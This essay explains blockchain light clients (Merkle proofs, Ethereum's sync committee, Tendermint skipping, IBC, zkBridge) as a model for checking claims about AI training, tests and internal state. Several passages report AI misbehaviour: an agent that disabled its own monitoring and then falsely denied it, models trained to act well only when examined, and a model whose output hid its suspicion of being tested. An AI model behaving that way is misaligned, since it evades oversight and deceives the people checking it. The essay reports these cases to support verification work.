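# Blockchain light clients as a model for verifying claims about an AI system's training and internal state

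## What would outsiders need to check about an AI model?

A blockchain is a public record, most often of payments, that many computers keep jointly so that no single computer can rewrite it. Keeping and checking a full copy takes a lot of storage and computing, and most users don't keep one. They can instead run a light client, a small program that uses short proofs to check what the record contains, without trusting whoever delivers the proofs.

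Outsiders depend on AI models that they cannot inspect, so they mostly take the developer's word for which data it trained a model on, how the model did on a safety test, or what its researchers saw in the model's internal numbers. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) wrote in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that claims about what large models can do rest on "trust and reputation", which they expected to become less reliable as more companies learned to build such models. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between the two fields by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), some of the tools that blockchain developers rely on could give outsiders a better basis for trusting these claims. How much the tools could help depends on what exactly needs checking.

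### What a model consists of

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units with connections running from each layer to the next. Each connection has a number called a weight, which sets its strength. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, for example, the sum is −2, which the unit passes on, usually after one more small step. A large model has billions of weights, stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has those files and the code to run them has the model. Many developers therefore keep the files secret and let customers only send prompts and receive answers.

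The weights stay the same across prompts until the developer changes the model. The model's activations are the numbers its units pass along while it works on a particular prompt, and they differ with every input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes activations as long lists of numbers that lie between the words going in and the words coming out. Nobody can read these lists like sentences, so researchers build tools to interpret them. A reader is any tool that turns activations into a score or a statement in words. One common reader is the probe, a small program that researchers train to detect a single property in the activations, such as whether the model is processing a false sentence.

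Developers produce a model's weights in a training run, in which software feeds the model one batch of examples after another, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly each time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage, pre-training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer refines the result, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, and large runs leave a series of them.

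### Tools from cryptography

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file that differs by a single character gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. So a person who has the right hash of a model's weights can check a download of several hundred gigabytes by hashing it and comparing the two short strings.

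A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer uses a private key to make signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. Web browsers use signature schemes to check that they are communicating with the authentic website, as Anthropic explained in a 2026 post on weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The check is reliable only if nobody can forge a signature without the private key. In the same post, Anthropic reported using one of its own models to find an improved attack on a signature scheme called HAWK.

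A commitment is a short published value that binds its maker to hidden data. The simplest kind is a hash. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, used hashes because their AI model had found software flaws much faster than the software's owners could repair them. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. The team instead published hashes, one of them 56 characters long, of some of its documents, and promised to replace each hash with a link to the document at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the owner. Anyone can then hash the document and compare. A match proves that the team already had exactly this document when it published the hash. To check whether the flaw is real or serious, somebody still has to read the document and try the attack. A bare hash also hides only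 what nobody can guess. Someone who wants to commit to a "yes" or a "no" has to mix in a long random number first, since otherwise anyone could hash both words and see which one matches.

A Merkle tree commits its maker to many items at once. Suppose a developer has four checkpoints, $W_1$ to $W_4$. It hashes each of them, which gives $h_1$ to $h_4$, and then hashes the hashes in pairs:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34})$$

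The developer publishes only the root. To show later that $W_3$ was among the four, the developer provides $W_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes $W_3$ to get $h_3$, combines that with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$, and checks whether the result matches the published root. If the developer has altered even one number in $W_3$, the result won't match. The hashes $h_4$ and $h_{12}$ form a Merkle proof. Doubling the number of items adds one hash to the proof, so a set of a million items needs only twenty. As with any commitment, the proof shows that an item belongs to the set and has not changed since, but it would work just as well for a checkpoint that the developer had filled with random numbers.

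The last tool, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Allen and colleagues describe how a company could use one with a secret model. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Most such proofs in use today are also succinct, meaning they are short and checking them takes far less work than repeating the computation. Succinctness and secrecy are separate properties, though blockchain projects often advertise "zero-knowledge" when they use only the succinctness.

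### Five kinds of claim

People who deal with an AI model from outside meet at least five kinds of claim about it. Evidence that would settle one of them often has no bearing on the next. (The provider in the table is the company that runs the model for customers, which is often the developer too.)

| Kind of claim | Example | Who makes it | Whom a false claim could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | This model gave this answer to this prompt | The provider | Customers, and auditors who examined another model |
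| Training | The model comes from this data, this procedure and this much computing | The developer | Regulators, customers, rival states |
| Test results | The model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in this test | The developer, or a tester working for it | Regulators, buyers, the public |
| Internal state | This probe gave this score while the model worked on this prompt | The developer's researchers | Safety auditors, regulators |
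| Self-report | "I did not suspect that this was a test" | The model | Users, and the developer itself |

A developer can sign any of these claims. It can then no longer deny having made the statement, and if it signs two statements that contradict each other, anyone can show the pair to a court or a newspaper. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of the key issued the statement and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show whether the statement is true.

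Outsiders would need to check which model produced an answer. A provider could quietly switch to a smaller, cheaper model and keep labeling its answers with the larger one's name. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, point out that customers of a cloud service have no guarantee that the intended model produced a response, and cannot run a large model themselves to check. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a similar problem with audits, in which an auditor correctly certifies one model, the provider then deploys a different one, and no user can tell. Claims about a model's identity also need careful wording, because customers seldom use a model on its own. ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues note, combines several models of different sizes with filters and web access,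 so "ChatGPT gave this answer" does not identify which model produced it.

Allen and colleagues reduce the identity claim to a formula, Output = Program(Input). In their example, a user asks a chatbot about a medical condition and gets an urgent demand for cryptocurrency payment. The model may have gone wrong, or an intruder may have replaced its answer. A proof of the formula would distinguish these two cases, but it would not make the answer good medical advice.

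A developer may hide data that taught the model something dangerous, or claim safety training that it skipped. Developers may also misreport training without malice. Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure and the improvised nature of the work to lead developers to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes they made. Outsiders can't reliably check a developer's account by repeating the training run and comparing the weights, because small hardware irregularities keep two runs with the same code and data from producing exactly the same weights. Repeating the runs would also be too expensive. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that checked models this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

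Outsiders would need to check that the developer tested the same model it sells, that it reported the bad runs along with the good ones, and that the test questions were not in the training data. A signature on a test result shows none of this, so a signed result can be accurate and still mislead. Aguirre and Millet worry about cheating with leaked test questions and about a subtler kind, in which a developer trains a model to behave well under examination and differently in use. They cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic deliberately built such a model. Honest scores can also mislead, since Bengio and colleagues find that pre-release test results often overstate how well a system does in practice.

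Claims about internal states are newer and even harder for an outsider to check. In 2026 Anthropic published results from a reader that turns Claude's activations into sentences. The sentences indicated that the model was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular programming set. The figure was below 1% for conversations with real users who had agreed to let their data be used. Outsiders cannot recompute either number because they do not have Claude's weights or activations. Anthropic did release its code, along with trained readers for several open models, so anyone can try the method on those models.

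A claim of this sort could be wrong in two ways. The activations may not have occurred as the developer says, which is a question about a computation and has a definite answer. Or they may have occurred, but the reader described them incorrectly. Anthropic warns that its reader sometimes invents details. In one case, it reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing of the kind. Mistakes about a text are easy to catch by checking the text, but there is no such original for checking a description of the model's reasoning.

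The remaining kind of claim, a model's self-report, is the only one that does not come from a company. A developer who signs a transcript of a model describing its own reasoning is attesting that the model produced those words. The signature does not show whether the words match what happened inside the model, and the developer may not know that any better than the customer does. In another of Anthropic's tests, on whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the reader found signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of cases, though Claude's written output never mentioned it. If the reader was right in even some of those cases, the model's own account left out something its examiners wanted to know.

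### Distrust of the developer and distrust of the model

An outsider may therefore have reason to distrust two parties. One is the developer, which can misstate what it did, withhold results or swap one model for another. To guard against this, outsiders need evidence that the developer could not have produced if its statement were false, which the cryptographic tools above are all meant to provide.

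A model can also produce false statements even when its developer is honest. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, had weakened the software that monitored it and then falsely denied it. The denial could have misled OpenAI itself. Even if OpenAI had signed the transcript in good faith and proved that a particular set of weights produced the denial, the denial would still have been false.

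The denial concerned something outside the model, so a person with access to the system could check whether the monitoring was in place. A model's statement about its own reasoning can be checked only by interpreting its activations, and that interpretation may be wrong. An outsider who wants to rely on self-reports therefore needs to know that the developer passed on the true output and activations, and that somebody can interpret those activations correctly.

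The user of a light client is better off because they can check data without relying on the sender's reputation, using a short calculation that rests on a few stated assumptions. For which of the five kinds of claim, if any, could a similar check replace trust in an AI model's developer?

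## How does a light client check a chain it does not run?

To check a fact about a blockchain, a light client needs a header it can rely on and a Merkle proof that connects the fact to that header. Merkle proofs work in much the same way on every chain. Most of a light client's work goes into telling genuine headers from fake ones, and how it can do this differs between chains.

### Bitcoin and proof of work

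*Bitcoin* (2008), the paper by Nakamoto that introduced the first blockchain, also described a light client, under the name simplified payment verification. Nakamoto wanted people to be able to pay each other online without a bank, and the main obstacle was double-spending. A signature shows that a coin's owner passed it to the recipient, but not that she hadn't already passed the same coin to somebody else. To rule that out, somebody has to keep a complete list of payments in an order that everyone accepts.

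Bitcoin's full nodes keep this list in blocks. Each block's header holds the hash of the previous header, the root of a Merkle tree of the block's transactions, and an arbitrary number called a nonce. To make a block, a node must do proof of work, which means trying one nonce after another until the hash of the header begins with enough zeros. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected number of attempts, but anyone can check the result by hashing the header once. When two versions of the chain compete, the nodes follow the one with more work.

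An attacker who wants to undo an old payment must redo the work for its block and for every block since, then overtake the honest nodes, which keep adding blocks in the meantime. Suppose the attacker finds the next block with probability $q$ and the honest nodes find it with probability $p = 1 - q$, where $q < p$. The chance that the attacker ever catches up from $z$ blocks behind is

$$\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^z$$

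which shrinks quickly as $z$ grows. Nakamoto also allowed for blocks that the attacker might prepare in secret while the recipient waits. With these included, a recipient who wants the risk below 0.1% has to wait for 5 further blocks if the attacker has 10% of the computing power, 24 blocks at 30%, and 340 blocks at 45%.

A light client downloads only the block headers. A header is about 80 bytes and a new block appears about every ten minutes, so a year of headers comes to 4.2 megabytes. The client requests headers from full nodes until it has reasonable evidence that it holds the chain with the most proof-of-work. To check a payment, it needs only the Merkle proof that links the payment to one of those headers. For a block of 2,000 transactions, the proof contains 11 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 352 bytes.

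The client can establish only that somebody used a lot of computing power to make a block containing the payment and that others built further blocks on top. It can't check whether the payer had the money, but the later blocks are evidence that the payment is valid, because honest full nodes refuse to build on a block that contains an invalid one. Nakamoto acknowledged that an attacker with most of the computing power could fool such a client with made-up payments, and expected businesses that receive many payments to keep running full nodes.

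### Ethereum's sync committee

Ethereum, another large blockchain, uses proof of stake. Its validators lock up a deposit, vote on blocks by signing them, and lose part of the deposit for certain kinds of cheating. There are too many votes for a light client to check in practice. Lion (2026), in *EIP-8390*, a draft proposal for changing Ethereum, counted 901,505 validators. When Ethereum's developers designed its light client in 2021, no small device could check that many signatures, so they settled for a sample of 512 validators, called the sync committee, which signs recent headers for light clients. Ethereum draws a new committee about every 27 hours.

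Ethereum's original light client specification, *Altair Light Client*, starts the client from the hash of one block header. The user has to get this hash from a source they trust, but everything else can come from any server. The server sends the header, the current committee's public keys, and a Merkle proof of five hashes (160 bytes). The client hashes the header and compares the result with the trusted hash. It then uses the Merkle proof to check that the keys are the ones recorded under the header's state root. If both checks succeed, the client has the real committee's keys and can check its signatures.

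From then on the client receives updates, each of which can contain two headers. The committee signed the newer one, which the specification calls the attested header. Ethereum's full set of validators has already voted to finalise the older header's block. Ethereum records its latest finalised block in its state, so a Merkle proof of six hashes (192 bytes) is enough to show that the older header is the one recorded under the newer header's state root. The committee's signature on the newer header therefore also authenticates the older one. Together, the signature and the six hashes form a finality proof, which is evidence that the older block will not be reversed.

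Checking 512 signatures one by one would still be slow for a phone. Ethereum uses a signature scheme that lets anyone merge many signatures on the same message into one. Each update contains the merged signature and 512 bits, one per committee member, showing who signed. The client checks the merged signature against the signers' keys in a single operation. It also checks that the blocks and the signature are in the right chronological order, and that none of them is later than the time on the client's clock.

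The client then counts the signers. To replace its finalised header with a newer one, it requires at least two thirds of the committee. In the specification this is a test on whole numbers, in which $n$ is the number of signers:

$$3n \geq 2 \times 512 = 1024$$

The smallest $n$ that passes is 342, since three times 341 is only 1023.

The specification also lets a client use updates signed by less than two thirds of the committee. The client keeps a second, "optimistic" header for the newest block that looks reasonably safe. It advances this header when the number of signers is more than half of the highest number it has recently seen, so if that was 500, it needs 251. An emergency rule covers periods when Ethereum fails to finalise blocks. If the finalised header falls more than about 27 hours behind, the client may adopt the best valid update it has received, even without two thirds of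 the committee, and an update needs only one signer to be valid. Developers can decide whether to use this rule. The risk might be reasonable for a wallet that only displays a balance, but probably not for a program that pays out other people's money.

A committee's keys are only useful for one period, so the client has to learn the next committee's keys before that period ends. Ethereum's state records both the current committee and the next one, so an update can include the next committee's keys with a Merkle proof, again five hashes long, that ties them to the header the current committee signed. When the finalised header moves into the new period, the client promotes the next committee to current and looks for the keys of the one after it. The client can't skip a period, because it would receive signatures from a committee whose keys it has never checked. After a month offline it has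 to work through about 26 handovers, and after a year about 320.

Later upgrades of Ethereum kept this procedure but changed the data. Ethereum's *Capella Light Client* added information about the execution payload, the part of a block that holds users' transactions, and Ethereum's *Deneb Light Client* adapted the client to a new payload format. In Ethereum's *Electra Light Client*, the relevant entries moved one level deeper in the state tree, so the finality branch grew from six hashes to seven (224 bytes) and the committee branches from five to six (192 bytes). This small change can stop a light client from working, because a Merkle proof is valid only for a particular position in the tree. Parity's *Snowbridge*, which includes a light client for Ethereum, had the old positions in its configuration and needed code changes for Electra.

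Lion's draft, from August 2026, would abolish the committee. The committee contains only 0.06% of the validators, and a member who signs a false header loses no deposit. Lion argues that sampling validators is no longer necessary, because one graphics processor can now prove within about six minutes that validators with two thirds of the total stake voted for a block. A client could check the proof in milliseconds. The change would break every light client that follows the current specification, and under the draft, somebody must set up a public service to produce the proofs before the change takes effect.

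### Skipping ahead in Tendermint

Tendermint, the software behind many blockchains in the Cosmos network, also has its validators sign blocks, but its light client can often skip long stretches of the chain. In *A Tendermint Light Client*, Braithwaite, Buchman and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is safe.

Each Tendermint validator has some voting power, and a block becomes part of the chain once validators with more than two thirds of the power have signed it. Each block also specifies the next block's validators. The slow way to follow the chain is to start from a trusted block, look up the next validators, check their signatures on the next block, and repeat. This always works, even if every block has entirely new validators. But on most Tendermint chains the validators change little from week to week, so most of the work of checking every block is unnecessary.

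The shortcut depends on an assumption about the validators that a trusted block appoints. For a limited time, those with more than two thirds of the voting power will follow the rules. Let $V$ be the total voting power of this group. The dishonest members then have less than $V/3$ between them. Now suppose the client receives a much later block, and members of the old group with more than $V/3$ of the old voting power have signed it. The dishonest members do not have enough power to account for all of these signatures:

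$$\text{power of the signers} > \frac{V}{3} > \text{power of the dishonest members}$$

At least one signer must therefore be honest, and one is enough because an honest validator signs only blocks that the network produced properly. The later block still needs signatures from more than two thirds of its own validators. The one-third test shows that an attacker did not invent the list of those validators and sign for everyone on it.

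Braithwaite and colleagues illustrate this with a client that trusts block 1 and wants to check block 17. Every validator has one vote. Block 1 appoints validators $p_1$ to $p_4$, at most one of whom can be dishonest under the assumption. The validators of block 17 are $p_5$ to $p_8$. None of them is in the first group, so the client can't conclude anything about block 17 yet. It downloads the block halfway between, block 9, and finds signatures from $p_3$ and $p_4$. These are two of the original four, which is more than a third, so at least one of them must be honest. The client accepts block 9, which appoints $p_3$ to $p_6$, and tries block 17 again from there. If both $p_5$ and $p_6$ have signed it, the client accepts block 17 without having looked at most of the blocks in between.

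A genuine block can fail the one-third test because the validators may have changed too much since the last trusted block. The client keeps such a block for later and tries a nearer one. It stops with an error only if the block itself is faulty, for example because a hash does not match. The client needs a single download in the best case, when the validators have not changed, and has to go through every block in the worst case, when they change completely with each one.

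The assumption of honesty has a time limit because the validators' deposits do. A validator who signs two conflicting blocks loses part of its deposit, but it can also leave and reclaim the money after a waiting period. After that, it could sign a false version of an old block at no cost. The client therefore relies on a block's validators only for a "trusting period", typically a few weeks, which must be shorter than the waiting period for deposits. In the notation of Braithwaite and colleagues, a trusted block with timestamp $T$ is usable at time $t$ only if

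$$t - TP < T < t$$

where $TP$ is the length of the trusting period. The client needs a roughly accurate clock for this check. If it stays offline until all its trusted blocks have expired, it can't recover by downloading more headers, and its user has to supply a new starting point.

### Light clients inside other blockchains

A light client can also run on a blockchain, as a program that all the full nodes of that chain execute. This lets one chain check what happened on another. The Inter-Blockchain Communication protocol (IBC) works this way. According to EconoTimes' *Cosmos to Contribute IBC Protocol to Linux Foundation’s LF Decentralized Trust* (2026), Cosmos says IBC has handled more than $50 billion in volume.

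Two chains that use IBC each run a light client of the other. Storage on a blockchain is expensive, so the client for Tendermint chains keeps only part of each header. According to the Cosmos documentation, it stores the state root, a hash of the next validators, and a timestamp. The client uses the state root to check data from the other chain. To check later headers, it uses the hash to identify the validators it can rely on and the timestamp to tell whether their trusting period has run out.

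A relayer submits a new header together with a full copy of an older header that the client has already accepted. The client checks that the copy produces the three items it stored for that older header. If they match, the client applies the Tendermint check to the new header, then extracts and stores the same three items from it.

Messages between the chains travel in packets. When a user on chain A sends tokens to chain B, A writes a commitment to the packet into its state, at a location determined by the identifier of its client for B and the packet's sequence number. A relayer then sends B the packet and a Merkle proof that A's state contains the commitment. B itself computes what the commitment should be and where A should have stored it, then checks the proof against A's state root in its light client.

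A dishonest relayer can't do much harm under this arrangement. If it changes the amount in a packet from 10 tokens to 1,000, the packet no longer matches the commitment. If it makes up a packet, it can't supply a valid Merkle proof. If it submits a genuine packet twice, B rejects the second copy because it records a receipt for each sequence number. A relayer can still withhold a packet, which then doesn't arrive until another relayer delivers it.

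IBC gives each packet a deadline so that tokens don't stay stuck if nobody delivers it. After the deadline, a relayer can prove to A that B's state contains no receipt for the packet, and A returns the tokens to the sender. To keep anyone from collecting the tokens on both chains, B must reject packets that arrive after the deadline, and A must check the proof against a header of B from after the deadline. Otherwise a relayer could use an older header to trigger the refund, then deliver the packet.

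When Cosmos connected IBC to Ethereum in 2025, it at first allowed only approved relayers. Cosmos noted that this restriction affected only whether packets would arrive, since the light clients still checked them the same way. But IBC also allows clients that don't check the other chain's validators. Cosmos' *System Architecture* lists an "attestor" client, which accepts a packet if enough members of a fixed group of trusted signers approve it. Users therefore have to find out which kind of client a connection uses to know what they are relying on.

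### Compressing the signatures with zkBridge

A phone can easily run a Tendermint light client, but running one on Ethereum is very expensive. Ethereum charges a fee, measured in units called gas, for every step of a program, and it has no built-in support for the type of signature that Cosmos chains use. In *zkBridge*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate that checking one such signature costs about 500,000 gas. A Cosmos header comes with about 128 signatures, so checking them all would take 64 million gas, or about $6,300 at the time. The checks would not have fit in a single Ethereum block, which was limited to 30 million gas.

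In Xie and colleagues' design, a relayer runs the light client's test on its own computers instead of on Ethereum and produces a succinct proof that the new header passed. A program on Ethereum, the updater contract, checks only the proof. The relayer does not have to be honest, because nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof for a header that fails the test.

To make such a proof, the relayer first has to express the test as a circuit, a very long series of additions and multiplications called gates. Checking one signature takes about 2 million gates. On Cosmos, the 32 validators with the most voting power hold more than two thirds of it, so the circuit for a header has about 64 million gates, which was too many for existing proof systems to handle in a reasonable time. But the circuit consists of 32 identical, independent parts, so Xie and colleagues built a proof system that gives each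 part to a different machine and combines the results into one proof. With 32 machines, this took 12.8 seconds.

The first proof was quick to make but large, at 1.95 megabytes, and checking it on Ethereum would have cost an estimated 78 million gas. So the relayer makes a second proof that the first is valid. The second proof system would have been too slow for the original circuit of 64 million gates, but the circuit for checking the first proof has only about 13 million. The second proof took another 5.4 seconds to make and was 131 bytes long, almost 15,000 times smaller than the first. Checking it cost 227,000 gas, whether the header had 8 signatures or 128.

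Headers and signatures are public, so zkBridge's proofs only need to be succinct. A proof shows only that a light client would have accepted the header, so it would still be valid if the validators had signed a false one.

Later systems made such proofs easier to build. Lee's *Succinct Unites 120 Cosmos Chains with Ethereum* describes software from the company Succinct that runs an ordinary program and generates a proof that it ran correctly. The engineers who connected Cosmos to Ethereum could therefore reuse an existing Tendermint light client instead of designing a circuit by hand. Proofs also became much faster. In Succinct's earlier *Tendermint X*, they took 5 minutes for a chain with 60 validators and 12 minutes for one with 150. The reported time for Cosmos' *solidity-ibc-eureka*, the code for the 2025 connection, was about 25 seconds.

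### One transfer from start to finish

Suppose Ana has 100 tokens on a Cosmos chain and wants to use them on Ethereum. The tokens can't literally move, since each chain keeps its own records. She has to lock them on the first chain and get 100 replacement tokens on the second. With zkBridge, the transfer goes as follows:

1. Ana sends her 100 tokens to a program on the Cosmos chain that locks them, and gives the Ethereum address where she wants the replacements. Say this happens in block 1,000. A Tendermint header contains the state root from after the previous block, so the lock first shows up under the state root of header 1,001.
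2. The validators sign block 1,001. The 32 largest signatures are enough for a two-thirds majority.
3. A relayer fetches header 1,001 from several full nodes. It spends about 18 seconds on the two proofs, discards the first one (1.95 megabytes) and sends the second (131 bytes) to Ethereum with the header.
4. The updater contract on Ethereum confirms that it already has header 1,000, checks the 131-byte proof for 227,000 gas, and stores header 1,001.
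5. Ana, or anyone acting for her, sends a Merkle proof of the lock to a second contract, which issues the replacement tokens. If the Cosmos chain's state were a simple tree with a million entries, this proof would have 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.
6. The second contract gets header 1,001 from the updater contract and checks the Merkle proof against its state root. It marks the lock as used, so that nobody can claim it again, and issues 100 tokens to Ana's address.

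Ethereum's nodes never receive the Cosmos chain's other transactions or its validators' signatures. They receive only the header, Ana's request and less than a kilobyte of proof. In August 2022 the check in step 4 cost about $7. Relayers can reduce this by proving many headers at once. With 32 headers per proof, the cost fell to 23 cents per header, but Ana would have to wait up to two minutes for her header to arrive.

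The zkBridge transfer was a prototype. On 28 March 2025, the Cosmos Hub sent a single token to Ethereum and back in the first live IBC transfer between the two, according to CryptoSlate's *Next-gen interoperability arrives for Cosmos and Ethereum*. This connection used the same basic steps, with IBC packets in place of Ana's lock. In published tests of its code, a relayer sent Ethereum about 51,000 bytes to deliver 25 packets together and 101,000 to deliver 50, or about 2 kilobytes for each additional packet. Sharing a proof also reduced the gas needed to deliver each returning token, from about 524,000 for a single token to about 173,000 in a batch of 50.

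In the other direction, the Cosmos Hub ran a light client of Ethereum. Gas costs much less on Cosmos chains, but the slow part was waiting for Ethereum's validators to finalise the block. Evans's *IBC Eureka Technical Walkthrough* puts this wait at 15 to 20 minutes, far longer than it takes to produce or check any of the proofs.

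## What does a light client still trust, and how have such checks failed?

Cosmos describes IBC as "trust-minimized" and warns that it is not completely trustless. The same is true of any light client, because its calculations are only worth something if certain conditions outside the client hold. There are six main ones:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| An honest quorum of validators | The client accepts headers of false or invalid blocks |
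| A correct trusted starting point | The client follows an attacker's chain from the beginning |
| Recent contact with the chain | Former validators can sign a false history at no cost |
| Sound verifier code | The client accepts proofs that it should reject |
| Available data | Nobody can make Merkle proofs or check the blocks behind the headers |
| Unbroken signatures and hashes | An attacker can sign for honest validators or swap committed data |

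### What the validators' signatures leave unchecked

A full node re-executes every transaction, so it rejects a block that spends tokens nobody had. According to Cosmos, the Tendermint light client tracks only which blocks the validators agreed on and does not verify that each change of state followed the chain's rules. If the validators sign a header for a state in which an attacker has locked a million tokens that never existed, the Merkle proof of the lock is valid, so the client accepts it.

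Some chains close this gap with proofs. A rollup is a blockchain that posts its data to a larger one, such as Ethereum. *IBC Attestations* (Evans, 2025) notes that ZK rollups, one type, directly prove that their state changes are valid. On a chain without such proofs, the client depends on the validators' honesty.

The Tendermint client has a partial defence against dishonest validators. Suppose they hold 40 of 100 votes, which is more than the one third that the client's rule for skipping blocks can tolerate. They can then sign a false header for a later block, invent a list of validators for it, and sign for everyone on the list. The client accepts the header. But the real chain also produces a block at that height, and anyone who has both headers can submit them to the client. It checks the signatures on each, then freezes and accepts no further headers or proofs from that chain. Timestamps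 that run backwards can also trigger a freeze. After a freeze, people have to decide by other means, such as a vote, how to repair any damage the attackers have done.

Signing two conflicting versions of the same record is a form of equivocation, and a client can freeze only if somebody shows it both versions. If dishonest validators hold 67 of the 100 votes, there may be only one version, because they can produce blocks alone and the 33 honest votes are too few to produce a competing block. All the headers have valid signatures and are consistent with each other, so the client has no reason to freeze. Cosmos calls this an "accepted risk" of the design. To limit the damage, IBC labels tokens by the channel they arrived through, so forged tokens from a captured chain do not mix with tokens from other chains.

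### Ethereum's missing penalty

Validators' deposits are meant to make dishonesty expensive, but as Lion pointed out, members of Ethereum's sync committee lose no deposit if they sign a false header. Even a validator already penalised for cheating elsewhere can serve on the committee until it leaves the network, according to eth2book's *Technical Overview*. *Unconditionally Safe Light Client* (Moshrefi, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore classifies the committee's security as "reputation-based".

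*EIP-7657* (Kissling, 2024) proposes taking part of a committee member's deposit if the member signs two different headers for the same time slot, approves two different successor committees, or signs finalised headers that cannot belong to the same chain. The draft deliberately does not penalise a member that signs only the false chain, because somebody may have tricked it into starting from the wrong block. A dishonest member could therefore avoid the penalty by skipping the genuine headers and signing only false ones.

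Even without this loophole, a penalty would have a limited effect. The committee's 512 members have each deposited 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency), or 16,384 ETH in total, and Ethereum could take the money only after the attack. Kissling advised anyone protecting more than that to add other safeguards, such as approval by several named signers.

Ethereum has not adopted the proposal, which is now marked "Stagnant". There was still no penalty in August 2026, when Lion proposed abolishing the committee. If light clients relied on all validators instead, an attacker who reversed a finalised block would lose a third of Ethereum's total stake, about 14 million ETH, or roughly 860 times the committee's combined deposits. Lion listed no external reviews of the draft as of 20 August.

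Some developers have found the committee good enough to build on. The company Succinct used it for a bridge called Telepathy and defended the choice in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Sync Committee*, while acknowledging the missing penalty.

Some light client designs don't need the committee. In Moshrefi and colleagues' design, the client asks nodes that have put down deposits, while other nodes, called watchers, look for false answers. For a transaction of up to $32,000, the user can wait five hours at no cost, or pay $7.45 for insurance and accept the answer immediately. The free option works only if at least one honest watcher can reach the client in time.

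In *Trustless Bridges via Random Sampling Light Clients*, Bhatt, Shirazi and Stewart (2025) raise a different objection, that the committee's members stay the same for a whole period, which gives an attacker time to target them. In their design, which connects the Polkadot blockchain to Ethereum, the relayer first has to state which validators signed a block. The light client then picks some of these validators at random and requests their signatures.

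Suppose $f$ of the $n$ validators are dishonest, where $f < n/3$, and no honest validator has signed the block. The relayer has to claim at least $n - f$ signatures, but at most $f$ of them can exist. The chance that one random pick lands on a signature the relayer can actually supply is therefore at most

$$\frac{f}{n-f} < \frac{1}{2}$$

With $m$ independent picks, the chance that a cheating relayer goes undetected is below $2^{-m}$, or less than one in a million for 20 picks. Checking this way takes much less work, but the bound still holds only if fewer than a third of the validators are dishonest.

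### What else the client needs from outside

A light client cannot easily detect that it started from the wrong header. If an attacker supplies the first header, that header can specify validators whose keys the attacker controls. All later signatures will then be valid, and the client will correctly verify a chain that nobody else uses. Bhatt and colleagues start their client from the chain's first block or from a trusted snapshot.

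The client needs recent contact with honest people both because its trusted blocks expire and because it has to learn about equivocation. If all its messages come from an attacker, it will never receive the conflicting header that would make it freeze. Similarly, Bhatt and colleagues assume at least one honest relayer because new headers may never arrive without one.

A header also does not guarantee that the data behind it is available. The state root fixes every value in the chain's state, but nobody can recover those values from the root alone. If the block's makers withhold the data, users can't make Merkle proofs about it, and full nodes can't re-execute the block to check that it is valid. Moshrefi and colleagues treat data availability and valid state changes as separate problems from consensus, and their light client addresses only consensus.

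An attacker who could forge signatures could sign as honest validators, who would then bear any penalty. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, during tests of AI models they had not yet released. Better code would not remove these weaknesses, because they are mathematical. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

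According to the statement, the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. These are newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. It is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses affect the older kinds of signature that Ethereum's and Cosmos' light clients check. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. If a blockchain changed its signatures, every light client that follows it would also need new code.

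### A faulty proof checker

On 7 October 2022, an attacker took 2 million BNB, then worth about $600 million, from a bridge between two blockchains linked to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Zellic, a security company, traced the theft to a flaw in the code that checked Merkle proofs. The flaw let the attacker pass off forged messages as genuine and make two withdrawals of 1 million BNB each.

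Only about $100 million reached other blockchains, because the attacker had to exchange the money through other bridges, which held limited funds. The faulty code apparently came from Cosmos' software, but Cosmos no longer used it to check proofs, and Zellic believed the replacement was safe.

Merkle proofs are among the simplest parts of a light client. The mathematics was sound, but the program carried out the check incorrectly, so the attacker didn't have to corrupt any validators or break a hash function. More advanced proofs leave more room for such mistakes. Bhatt and colleagues avoided succinct proofs in their bridge partly because these are hard to implement securely. If the circuit for a succinct proof omits one of the light client's checks, a relayer can make a valid proof for a header that the light client should reject.

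### A genuine signature on false data

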